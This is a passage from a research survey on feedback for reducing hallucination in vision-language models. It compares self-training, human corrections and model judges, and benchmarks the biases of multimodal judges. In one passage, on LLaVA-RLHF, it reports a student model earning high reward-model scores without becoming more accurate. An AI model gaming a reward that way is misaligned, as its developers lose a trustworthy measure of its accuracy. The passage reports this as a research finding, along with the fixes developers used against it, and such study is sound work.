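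| OSCAR 13B, MM-Vet | 37.6 | 37.4 | 35.6 | 36.5 |
| Triangular consistency 7B, MM-Vet | 30.5 | 33.1 | 33.9 | – |
| Triangular consistency 7B, GQA | 62.0 | 63.4 | 63.3 | – |

The 7-billion-parameter OSCAR student's hallucination rate fell by 17 points in the first round, 3.4 in the second and 1.0 in the third. Both OSCAR students also mentioned fewer of the objects in the images, so more cautious captions may explain some of the reduction. The larger student's MM-Vet score fell slightly, but small changes on MM-Vet mean little because the two papers report scores two points apart for the same untrained 7-billion-parameter model.

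Deng and colleagues suggest that their gains shrink because unlabeled images contain limited usable information. They also warn that training a model on its own output can reinforce its biases and hallucinations. Their method brought modest gains for a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. After one round, its score rose from 53.1 to 55.0 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, but fell from 81.5 to 80.8 on the general benchmark MMBench.

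Training can also make a model a worse judge. Wang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a version trained to solve visual problems. The trained version was better at answering, but it averaged 57.2 on two benchmarks for judges, down from 61.3 before the training. Training LLaVA-Critic-R1 on the same problems lowered its score as a judge from 68.1 to 62.9.

If a method uses the latest student as its next judge, the student could therefore become a less accurate judge even as its answers improve. Yu and colleagues name the original OmniLMM as the labeler, so it presumably judged every round by the same standard while the student changed.

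### What the theory of self-rewarding proves

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give a mathematical account of repeated self-training in language models. In their account, the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current model, $\pi_t$, assigns to it:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

Training uses a loss related to DPO, with the previous version of the model as the reference. A model that fits these rewards perfectly has probabilities

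$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

The exponent is greater than 1, so the most probable answer becomes more probable. Suppose a model is asked the color of a banana in a photograph and gives "yellow" a probability of 70% and "red" 30%, and $\beta$ is 1. The probability of "yellow" rises to 84% after one round, 97% after two, and 99.9% after three, whatever color the banana is.

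The main theorem concerns how often the final model is still unsure of its own favorite answer, $y_T^*(x)$, meaning the answer to which it gives the highest probability. After $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each, the theorem states that with high probability

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x) \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}$$

where

$$A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \sqrt{\kappa_0\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{1-T}}$$

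$\delta$ sets how much doubt counts as unsure, and $\lesssim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. $c$ is the lowest probability that any version assigns to its most likely answer to any prompt. $\gamma$ is the smallest difference in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely.

The remaining quantity, $\kappa_0$, measures the original model's uncertainty. It is the average of $1/p$ over all prompts, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the favorite answer. If $p$ is 50% for half of the prompts and 10% for the others, $\kappa_0$ is the average of 2 and 10, which is 6.

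The term $B_T$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, while $A$ remains. Fu and colleagues therefore expect large early gains followed by a plateau. They also prove that a single round can fail in hard cases if the original model is too uncertain for the amount of data.

OSCAR's results follow the same pattern, but they don't confirm the theory, because OSCAR uses a different reward and many kinds of training have diminishing returns.

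The proof assumes that training can reach the ideal updated model. It also assumes that $c$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero in every round, so some of the stability is assumed rather than proved. Most importantly, the theorem is about confidence, not correctness, so the model that is 99.9% sure of a yellow banana counts as a success under the paper's definition. Fu and colleagues nonetheless describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its biases.

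### Does self-feedback only sharpen what the model already knows?

The reward in the theory, by construction, only makes a model more certain of the answers it already gives most often, which is a common objection to self-feedback in general. Questions about single claims don't have this limit, because the model's answers can contradict its most probable caption. Suppose a model mentions a microwave in 60% of its captions for an image but gives "no" a probability of 75% when asked whether the image contains one. Rewarding probable captions makes mentions of the microwave more common, while rewarding captions that pass the check makes them rarer.

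Yu and colleagues compared two similar ways of choosing among answers from LLaVA 1.5 7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. Their score, based on how training had changed an answer's probability, reduced hallucination more than choosing the answers to which OmniLMM assigned the highest probability. The feedback therefore contained information that OmniLMM's confidence in a text did not.

A weaker version of the objection, that the model may learn to write what it could already recognize without getting better at seeing, is harder to dismiss. If so, descriptions should improve much more than answers to direct questions, and they do. OmniLMM's hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell by more than three quarters, but its accuracy on AMBER's questions rose by only 1.5 points. OSCAR cut the 7-billion-parameter student's hallucination rate by 44%, but the student's POPE score rose only from 85.9 to 86.2, even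 with the help of object labels.

Wang and colleagues had LLaVA-Critic-R1 choose among 128 of its own answers without outside labels. This also added little to its average score on five benchmarks of reasoning and general visual ability.

| How the answer was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single answer | 54.9 |
| Most common answer | 58.3 |
| Choice by the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.4 |
| Choice by LLaVA-Critic-R1 itself | 64.0 |
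| Correct answer whenever one of the 128 is correct | 93.9 |

The original model was barely better than a vote, and most of the further gain came after training on outside preference labels. The last row is an overestimate of how much the model knew, because many questions are multiple choice and 128 attempts will often include a lucky guess.

In *SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026), the model creates problems similar to the test questions, so its answers to the test questions don't have to be judged. BAGEL-7B, which can generate images as well as understand them, first chooses an answer, such as "red", and then makes an image to fit it, such as a red banana. The model still has to check that the image matches, and programs written by people draw the charts and diagrams.

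Kaya and colleagues report an average relative gain of 6.39% across 17 benchmarks from fine-tuning the model on such problems. Training it on its judgements of its own answers gained 0.87%, and three methods based on agreement among its answers gained between 0.59% and 2.07%. But putting the invented problems in the prompt, without any training, gained 6.98%. So the model must already have had most of the ability it needed, and the examples helped it use that ability.

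## How does model feedback compare with human corrections?

People can compare two answers, mark the false parts of an answer, or rewrite those parts. Only rewriting gives the student the correct text. If every answer the student samples calls a red banana yellow, ranking those answers can't fix the color, but a person can write "red". Yet in the most direct comparison so far, model feedback reduced hallucination much more than human corrections did, though a flaw in the comparison makes the reason hard to identify.

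### Choosing between whole answers

For LLaVA-RLHF, from 2023, crowdworkers compared two answers and picked the one with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither had any. According to *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, 10,000 of these comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each.

The developers trained a reward model on the choices, then used it to guide the student's reinforcement learning. The reward model sometimes missed hallucinations in the student's answers, so the student could get high scores without becoming more accurate. To make this harder, the developers gave the reward model extra facts about each image, such as five captions from COCO. They also penalized long answers, and wrong answers to questions with a known solution.

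### Marking the false parts

*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) introduced M-HalDetect, a dataset of 16,000 image descriptions written by the model InstructBLIP. Ten annotators labeled segments of each description as accurate, inaccurate or analysis, with a fourth label for cases they couldn't decide. "Analysis" covers interpretations, such as a remark that a street looks lively. The separate label was useful because a reward model trained only to tell accurate from inaccurate text gave such remarks very high scores.

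Gunjal and colleagues then trained InstructBLIP to make accurate segments more probable and inaccurate ones less probable. In a human evaluation, this reduced hallucination by 41%. Using a reward model to pick the best of 64 answers reduced it by 55%. Picking the best of 16 answers with the same reward model reduced hallucination by 57% in mPLUG-Owl, but by only 15% in LLaVA. Human labels on one model's answers can therefore be much less useful for another model.

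*HalLoc* (2025) criticizes M-HalDetect's labels as too coarse, because a marked segment can contain both true and false words. It offers 155,000 samples with labels on individual tokens. Models can also do the labeling. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) had proprietary models label sentences, then trained a detector on the labels. Yu and colleagues note that the detector has 40 billion parameters and that a 34-billion-parameter model rewrites the sentences it flags.

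### Correcting the false parts

For *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to rewrite only the wrong segments of a model's answer. They argue that it is often unclear which of two long answers is better, because each has its own mistakes, and that even a clear choice doesn't show what the right answer is. In the kitchen caption, an annotator would change "yellow" to "red", move the man to the doorway and delete the microwave. The corrected caption becomes the preferred answer and the original becomes the rejected one. Several of the RLHF-V researchers later built RLAIF-V, which checks single claims with open models.

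The dataset had 1,400 prompts. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3%, numbers for 16.5% and attributes for 10.0%.

Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens in an answer, so a corrected word counts no more than any other. Dense DPO replaces this sum with a weighted average:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big]$$

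Here $y_u$ contains the unchanged tokens and $y_c$ the tokens in corrected segments, which get a weight of $\gamma = 5$. The normalizer $N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$ stops longer answers from getting higher scores. If 2 of 20 tokens are in a corrected segment, $N$ is 18 + 5 × 2 = 28, and those two tokens carry 36% of the weight instead of 10%.

The student was Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model. Before learning from the corrections, it was fine-tuned on VQAv2, a set of image questions answered by people. The last two columns come from MHumanEval, the human evaluation of 146 answers.

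| Training | Object HalBench, responses with hallucinated objects | Answers with any hallucination | Answers with hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 74.7% | 33.6% |
| VQAv2 only | – | 65.1% | 34.3% |
| VQAv2 and corrections, ordinary DPO | – | 57.5% | 21.9% |
| VQAv2 and corrections, dense DPO | 12.2% | 55.5% | 21.9% |

Half of the improvement in the overall rate came from VQAv2, but only the corrections reduced hallucinated objects. The extra weight on corrected segments made a difference of just three answers, possibly because the text before the first correction is identical in both answers and so already cancels out in ordinary DPO.

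Yu, Yao and colleagues also tested whether the corrections weakened the habit of mentioning objects that usually go together. They compared how often models hallucinated common objects across all images with how often they did so in scenes where those objects are typical, such as kitchens and streets. The rate was 1.7 points higher in typical scenes for the trained model, compared with 9.2 for LLaVA 1.5 and 5.0 for GPT-4V. But the trained model hallucinated far less across all images, so its relative increase was about 43%, almost exactly the same as LLaVA 1.5's. The corrections made these hallucinations rarer, but the remaining ones still followed the same associations.

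To compare corrections with preferences, the team trained Muffin on 2,200 preferences from LLaVA-RLHF instead. Training on 200 corrections worked about as well. However, people had corrected Muffin's own answers, while the preferences were between answers from LLaVA-RLHF's model. When the team applied its data and method to LLaVA, the hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms, compared with about 26% for Muffin. Corrections may therefore have seemed more effective partly because they were of Muffin's own answers.

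### A larger human dataset

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over 120,000 human-ranked pairs of answers for *MM-RLHF*, covering about 30,000 questions, including ones about charts, mathematics, video and safety. More than 50 annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, ranked the answers and explained their rankings. If all the answers were equally poor, the annotators wrote a correct one. If all were equally good, they added errors to create a rejected answer.

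The image answers came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models with 72 billion parameters, and none of the answers came from the main student, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Training still improved the student's conversational ability by 19.5% and its safety by 60%, so answers from other models can be useful. But a student can learn to converse well or refuse a harmful request partly by imitating the form of better answers, which doesn't help it recognize what is in an image.

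### People and models on the same prompts

Yu and colleagues compared model feedback with human corrections, using LLaVA 1.5 7B as the student and prompts from a later version of RLHF-V's dataset. The first run used the dataset's human corrections, and the second used LLaVA-NeXT's judgements of the student's own answers. The third kept the model-labeled pairs but replaced the preferred answers with the human-corrected ones. Before training, the student hallucinated in 54.5% of its Object HalBench responses.

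| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Responses with hallucinated objects | Accuracy on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other model's answer, corrected by a person | Other model's original answer | 28.5% | 76.4% |
| Student's answer, chosen by LLaVA-NeXT | Student's answer | 10.1% | 80.1% |
| Other model's answer, corrected by a person | Student's answer | 25.7% | 73.3% |

The first two rows don't show that LLaVA-NeXT is a better judge than a person, because they also differ in whose answers were judged and in the form of the feedback. The human dataset contained no answers from LLaVA 1.5 7B, and people corrected answers while LLaVA-NeXT chose between them.

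The third row doesn't isolate the judge either, because the student could learn to tell the two answers in each pair apart by style.

In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) note that published datasets differ in their prompts, in the models that answered and in who judged the answers. Researchers also often train different models on them, so it is hard to tell which difference caused an improvement. Their own method uses no judge. The model writes the rejected answer with restricted access to the image, and training on the resulting pairs is competitive with training on much larger datasets. How the pairs are made may therefore matter as much as who labels them.

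### The experiment that would separate them

The missing experiment would have people label the student's own answers. With the same training in every case, there are four combinations:

| | Other models' answers | Student's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| People judge | 28.5% | not tested |
| LLaVA-NeXT judges | not tested | 10.1% |

Both judges should choose between the same two answers, so that the form of feedback is the same too. If people's choices on the student's own answers brought hallucination down to around 10%, the advantage of model feedback would come from using the student's own answers. A much lower rate would mean that LLaVA-NeXT's mistakes were limiting the student's improvement. Another run in which people corrected the student's answers would show what corrections add.

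The experiment needn't be expensive. One round of Yu and colleagues' main training used 4,000 prompts, with at most two pairs for each. At LLaVA-RLHF's price of $0.30 per pair, collecting human choices for 8,000 pairs would cost $2,400, although careful annotators would charge more.

Earlier projects collected human feedback on a model's own answers but did not compare it with feedback from a model judge. M-HalDetect's annotators labeled answers from InstructBLIP, and training on those labels considerably reduced the model's hallucination. LLaVA-RLHF's crowdworkers also judged answers from the model to be trained, yet people found hallucinations in 72.6% of the 13-billion-parameter version's MHumanEval answers, compared with 67.1% for LLaVA 1.5 7B. The crowdworkers' choices may not be the cause, because they influenced training only through a weak reward model.

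### What the GPT-4V comparison adds

The comparison with GPT-4V also suggests that accurate labels are not enough. People agreed with GPT-4V's pairs almost as often as with LLaVA-NeXT's (92.3% and 96.7%), but the student hallucinated in 37.9% of its responses after GPT-4V's feedback, compared with 20.6% after LLaVA-NeXT's. GPT-4V had judged other models' answers, and had judged them on more than accuracy. Either difference could explain the gap.

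Yu and colleagues also found that the student hallucinated less when they added RLHF-V's human corrections to the model feedback. Adding data from HA-DPO, which builds its pairs by rule, helped as well. The human corrections may have covered mistakes that LLaVA-NeXT missed, but the student also had more data. A run with the same amount of extra model feedback would show whether the gain came from the human corrections or from the extra data.

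### Corrections of the student's own answers

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, tested a related explanation, that DPO works poorly with corrected answers because the student would rarely write them. Their test keeps the answers close to the student's own, but the corrections came from GPT-4V, so the test doesn't evaluate people as judges.

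Their argument rests on how DPO weights its pairs. With $d(y)$ again standing for the change in an answer's log-probability, each pair's weight in an update is proportional to

$$\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Suppose the student's own answers typically have a log-probability of −50, while a corrected answer has −150. If training raises the corrected answer to −100 and leaves the rejected one unchanged, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.007 with $\beta$ at 0.1. Training on that pair then almost stops, although the student is still very unlikely to write the corrected answer.

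Yang and colleagues' method, OPA-DPO, therefore trains the student model, LLaVA 1.5, to give the corrections a higher probability before DPO begins. The student answers 4,800 prompts, and GPT-4V corrects each false sentence with as few changes as possible. The researchers then fine-tune the student on these corrected answers and on reference answers before training it with DPO. The AMBER figures below are for descriptions, not yes-or-no questions.

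| Training | 7B, AMBER responses with hallucinations | 7B, Object HalBench | 13B, AMBER responses with hallucinations | 13B, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 55.7% | 31.8% | 51.0% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 23.0% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 28.0% | 21.4% | 31.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 16.3% |

Combining fine-tuning with DPO was clearly best, but that doesn't prove the explanation, because fine-tuning on correct answers helps by itself. If fine-tuning also made DPO more effective, DPO should have lowered the rate more after fine-tuning than without it. It did for the larger student on AMBER, where DPO lowered the rate by 8.6 points after fine-tuning and by 4.3 without it. For the smaller student, DPO lowered the rate by about 12 points either way, so the effects of the two steps just added together.

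Yang and colleagues also measured the probability of 200 heavily corrected answers. DPO alone barely changed this probability, consistent with their argument, but it still cut the smaller student's hallucination rate on Object HalBench by more than half. Much of that reduction presumably came from making the student's original, false answers less probable, which doesn't require it to learn the corrected text.

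The fine-tuning result seems surprising because, in an experiment by Chen and colleagues, training LLaVA-1.5 to imitate a much stronger model's captions doubled its rate of responses with hallucinations. GPT-4V's corrections stayed close to the student's wording, while the stronger model's captions included details that the student could not detect.

In Yang and colleagues' retest, the 7-billion-parameter RLAIF-V student hallucinated in 16.2% of its AMBER responses and 16.0% of its Object HalBench responses. OPA-DPO did better on both, with less than a third as much data. But OPA-DPO did worse on MMHal-Bench (45% compared with 38%) and mentioned fewer of the objects in AMBER's images (47.9% compared with 50.4%). The two methods aren't independent, because OPA-DPO's reference answers are preferred answers from RLAIF-V's dataset. Still, the results show that corrections can work about as well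 as choices when they start from the student's own answers. This makes it more likely that the human corrections in Yu and colleagues' test did poorly because of whose answers people had corrected.

### What the feedback costs

RLAIF-V's 7-billion-parameter student learned from 16,000 prompts over four rounds. Collecting the data took 384 GPU-hours, including the time to generate the answers. The table gives an estimated cost for human feedback on the same number of prompts. It uses the hourly wage that Yu and colleagues paid the annotators of their benchmark, RefoMB, and an assumed GPU price.

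| Feedback | Reported effort | Estimate for 16,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Open model checks single claims | 384 GPU-hours | about $770 at $2 per GPU-hour |
| Crowdworkers choose between answers | $0.30 per pair | $9,600 for two pairs per prompt |
| Trained annotators score, rank and explain | over 8 minutes per long question | over $21,000 at $10 an hour |

Speed may matter more than price. An open model labeled all four rounds in two days, while Zhang and colleagues' annotators needed two months for one dataset. Nguyen and colleagues also list annotator disagreement as a drawback of human feedback.

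### What people catch that models miss

Zhang and colleagues argue that people are better than models at comparing answers that differ only slightly and at handling ambiguous or incomplete questions. In their tests, GPT-4o was significantly worse than human experts at comparing answers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may have closed some of this gap.

People can also correct an error that appears in all of the student's answers. Methods that choose between two of those answers can't do this when both contain the same hallucination, which Yang and colleagues see as the main weakness of such methods. A model can write corrections too, as GPT-4V did for OPA-DPO, but only for mistakes it detects.

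Developers can combine human and model feedback. Zhang and colleagues used their human rankings to train a 7-billion-parameter reward model that writes a critique before it gives a score. To create the training critiques, they had GPT-4o expand the annotators' brief explanations and instructed it not to add new claims. The reward model outperformed several judges with 72 billion parameters, and they propose using it alongside human annotators to label more data at lower cost.

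## What do multimodal judges get wrong?

To test a judge, researchers show it an image, a question and two answers, one of which is already labeled as better based on human judgment or an answer key. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks that answer, so guessing scores 50%. Some judges favor whichever answer comes first, so researchers shuffle the order. They also often repeat each comparison and take a majority vote.

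### The main benchmarks

Most studies report scores on *VL-RewardBench*, a deliberately difficult set of 1,250 pairs. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) had four small models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, judge a large pool of existing pairs and kept those that all four got wrong. People then removed pairs with wrong or ambiguous labels, which left 749 pairs about hallucination and 183 about general questions. The remaining 318 pairs concern reasoning and did not go through this filter.

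LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored far below chance on the hallucination pairs because the filter that selected them included another version of the same model. On randomly chosen pairs with the same mix of tasks, Gemini models were right more than 95% of the time. VL-RewardBench therefore measures how well a judge performs on unusually hard pairs, not how often it errs in ordinary use.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) uses no such filter for its 5,211 pairs, which also cover knowledge, coding and safety. For questions about knowledge and mathematics, it pairs a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so that differences in style do not reveal which is better. Experts rejected about 40% of the right answers because the reasoning behind them was flawed.

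The table shows accuracy on both benchmarks. The scores for the last two judges come from *Learning What Matters* (2026), which introduced VL-MDR. The IXC-2.5-Reward scores are from 2025.

| Judge | Parameters | Trained as a judge | VL-RewardBench, all pairs | VL-RewardBench, hallucination | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 7B | no | 28.3% | 19.1% | – |
| Qwen2-VL | 72B | no | 39.5% | 32.8% | – |
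| Llama 3.2 | 11B | no | 42.9% | 38.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 90B | no | 56.2% | 57.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | not public | no | 65.8% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 7B | yes | 65.8% | 62.5% | – |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 7B | yes | 73.0% | 79.8% | – |
| VL-MDR | 7B | yes | 73.1% | 75.2% | – |

Larger models judge better than smaller ones from the same family, but training matters more than size. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) reports that its 7-billion-parameter reward model outperformed every other open model in the comparison. *Rationale Matters* (2026) reports that a trained judge scored 75.2% overall and 93.1% on the hallucination pairs.

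These hallucination scores may overstate the judges' ability. Li and colleagues took the pairs from POVID, RLHF-V and RLAIF-V, public datasets that developers can also use to train judges. A judge trained on them may have seen some of the test pairs or learned how their rejected answers typically differ from the preferred ones.

A third benchmark, MM-RLHF-RewardBench, has only 170 samples but uses a stricter measure. As *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) explains, a judge gets credit for a prompt only if it ranks every pair of answers to that prompt correctly. If a prompt has three pairs and a judge has an 80% chance of ranking each one correctly, independently of the others, it gets credit only 51% of the time.

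MMRB2, the successor to Multimodal RewardBench, includes a task on judging edited images. In *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) tested judges on this task by having them score each edited image separately. GPT-5 reached 61.9%, Gemini 3 Flash 62.1% and Qwen3-VL-8B only 41.9%. A reward model trained on human preferences and on critiques by GPT-5 reached 69.3%. Even recent general models make many errors on this task, but comparing two edited images differs from checking a text against an image.

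### Do errors come from perception or reasoning?

Li and colleagues conclude that judges fail mainly at perception. GPT-4o-mini misjudged 67.9% of pairs where the error was about whether an object exists, and Qwen2-VL-7B misjudged 80.9% of pairs where it was about recognizing things such as text or positions. The average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%.

However, researchers had filtered the perception pairs, but not the reasoning pairs, to keep only those that four models got wrong. That filter would make any kind of pair look difficult.

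Results on Multimodal RewardBench suggest the opposite. GPT-4o was right on 87.2% of the pairs with short answers about what is in an image, but on 67.6% for mathematics and 62.1% for coding. However, the wrong short answers were other options or numbers, which may be easier to reject than a subtle mistake in a long description. Neither benchmark can show which kind of error is more common, because each made one kind easier to catch.

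Two studies from 2026 suggest that multimodal judges often see the visual errors they fail to flag.

### Preferring the fuller answer

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) removed the images from two benchmarks and had models judge the answers. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 66.5% to 65.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 66.9% to 64.9%. LLaVA-1.6-34B did slightly better without the images. On VL-RewardBench, the images added between two and four points.

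The judges were mostly relying on how much each answer offered. To measure this, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image or considering accuracy. They then compared the judge's accuracy in two groups of pairs:

$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{fuller answer preferred}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{fuller answer rejected}}$$

Informativeness bias (IB) is a judge's accuracy when human labelers preferred the fuller answer minus its accuracy when they rejected it. GPT-4o was right 85.3% of the time in the first case and 26.3% in the second, an IB of 59 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an IB of 40.6 points.

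GPT-4o's overall accuracy looks respectable because people preferred the fuller answer in 68% of the pairs. If they had preferred it in half of the pairs, GPT-4o would have been right only about 56% of the time.

In the kitchen example, a judge with this bias would choose "A ripe yellow banana lies on the wooden table" over "There is fruit on the table". In a similar case from Zou and colleagues, one answer invents a name for a park and the other correctly says the image doesn't show the name. The judge had replied correctly when asked for the name directly, but it chose the answer that invented one.

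Part of the bias may come from the instructions, which list accuracy alongside helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, so four of the five criteria can favor a fuller answer. People received the same criteria, though, and still rejected the fuller answer in about a third of the pairs. Some of them may have preferred a shorter answer even when the fuller one wasn't false, so the 59 points probably include some disagreement about style.

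GPT-4o did not become a more accurate judge when it first described the image or answered the question itself. Its accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge fell from 66.5% to 65.8% when it could refer to its own caption, and to 65.1% when it could refer to its own answer. These texts don't necessarily mention the details on which the two answers being judged differ, so a judge may accept a false detail that it can't check, or reject a true one because its own answer left it out.

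Zou and colleagues' method, BIRCH, starts from the two answers instead. The judge corrects every claim that conflicts with the image, merges the corrected answers into one text, and compares the original answers with that text. In effect, this makes the judge check details it might otherwise skip, much as claim-level checking does.

| GPT-4o as judge | Accuracy | When people preferred the fuller answer | When people rejected it |
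|---|---|---|---|
| Normal instructions | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

BIRCH roughly doubles the time per judgement. It helps weak models less because they make poorer corrections. LLaVA-1.5-13B gained 3.3 points, compared with 9.3 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o still chose wrongly in more than half of the pairs where people had rejected the fuller answer. Zou and colleagues corrected labels in both benchmarks, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in other studies.

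### Rewarding a coherent answer that is visually wrong

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often judges miss an error they can see. They changed a visual detail in a correct answer, such as a color or a count, and left the reasoning intact. The judge had to choose between the two versions and, separately, answer a direct question about the visual content.

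When the judge chose wrongly and also got the direct question wrong, Park and colleagues attributed the error to poor perception. When it chose wrongly but got the direct question right, it had relied on the answer's description of the image instead of its own perception.

| Judge | Correct choices | Errors with wrong perception | Errors despite correct perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
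| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

In more than half of their errors, the first two judges could answer the visual question. This is further evidence that direct questions can bring out knowledge that a model does not use when it judges a whole answer. Park and colleagues tested only small judges this way, so the proportion may differ for larger ones.

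The untrained judges detected more than 80% of the altered answers that contained both a wrong visual detail and faulty reasoning. When only the visual detail was wrong, their accuracy fell by more than ten points. This doesn't show that judges are better at catching faulty reasoning, because two errors are easier to notice than one. Testing that would require answers in which only the reasoning was changed.

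The third judge in the table, Perception-Judge, is Flex-Judge after training on such altered answers. Each training example has an unaltered image, a correct answer, a version of that answer with a false visual detail, and a version with both a false detail and faulty reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the judge ranks the three answers and receives a reward of 1 for the right order, 2/3 if two adjacent answers are swapped, 1/3 if the order is further off but not reversed, and 0 if it is reversed.

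This training cut the judge's error rate on altered answers from 23.5% to 14.3% with only 3,000 examples. The test uses the same kind of alteration as the training data, so it may overstate how well the judge handles students' real mistakes.

The gains were smaller on the ordinary answers in MLLM-as-a-Judge. Excluding ties, agreement with human choices rose from 62.3% to 64.5% for Flex-Judge and from 66.3% to 69.1% for Qwen3-VL-4B, compared with 73.6% for GPT-4o.

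Park and colleagues also report that Perception-Judge matches GPT-4o when scoring single answers, with an average correlation with human scores of 0.466 against 0.439. But they seem to have calculated the two averages differently. GPT-4o's 0.439 is the average of its correlations on the 14 individual datasets, and the same calculation for Perception-Judge gives only 0.350, which puts GPT-4o clearly ahead.

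Most of the gain in scoring was also possible without the altered answers. In a comparison with 10,000 examples each, ordinary preference pairs raised Flex-Judge's reported correlation from 0.404 to 0.454, and pairs made from altered answers raised it to 0.458. Having the judge rank the correct answer and both altered versions together raised it to 0.476.

### Changing the image, the question or the answer's context

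A judge that relies on the image should give an answer a lower score when the image is removed. Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested 26 judges in this way on 1,804 samples in *MM-JudgeBias*. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10 with the correct image and question, then scored the same answer text again after one of nine changes.

Five of the changes remove or replace something essential, so the score should fall. Write $y$ for the first score and $\hat{y}$ for the second. The measure, Bias-Deviation, is the average fall as a share of the largest possible fall:

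$$\text{BD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1}\right]$$

If a judge scores an answer 9 with the image and 5 with a black square in its place, the value is 4/8, or 0.5. Higher values are better.

| Change | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Average of all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| No question | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
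| Black image and no question | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Unrelated question | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Unrelated image | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

Nearly all judges notice when an answer doesn't fit the question, which they can tell from the text alone, but many fail to notice when it doesn't fit the image. GPT-5.1 would on average lower a score of 9 to only about 6.6 if an unrelated photograph replaced the original. The judges in the first three columns used extended reasoning.

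A low value isn't always a mistake. An answer that describes the image correctly may deserve some credit even without a question, so it is unclear how far the score should fall in the second row. A judge might also treat a black image as a technical fault. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three judges and let them decline to score. GPT-5 mini declined in 17% of cases, but its overall result on the benchmark hardly changed (0.612 to 0.595). The unrelated image is the clearest test because the judge has a real picture that contradicts the answer.

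The other four changes should not affect the score. They include adding a caption of the image to the question, altering the image's appearance and printing words from the question on it. Here the measure is Bias-Conformity:

$$\text{BC} = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{|y-\hat{y}|}{\max(y-1,\,10-y)}\right]$$

A value of 1 means the score never changes. The average was 0.91 when an irrelevant image was added to a text-only task, but 0.84 when the image's appearance changed. At 0.84, a score of 9 shifts by about 1.3 points, which could easily reverse the ranking of two similar answers if a judge scored them under slightly different conditions.

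Better instructions helped somewhat. Lee and colleagues had judges break the task into criteria and inspect the image, question and answer in turn before giving a score. This raised the average over all nine changes from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini, but barely affected LLaVA-Critic-7B. Simply telling LLaVA-Critic to check all three inputs made it worse (0.647 to 0.600).

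### Order, length and self-preference

Lee and colleagues found that multimodal judges also have three other biases first described in judges of text. They tested five judges by reversing the order of two answers, and the judges varied widely in how consistently they kept the same preference. The judges were even more vulnerable to length, and some strongly preferred the wordier of two answers with the same meaning.

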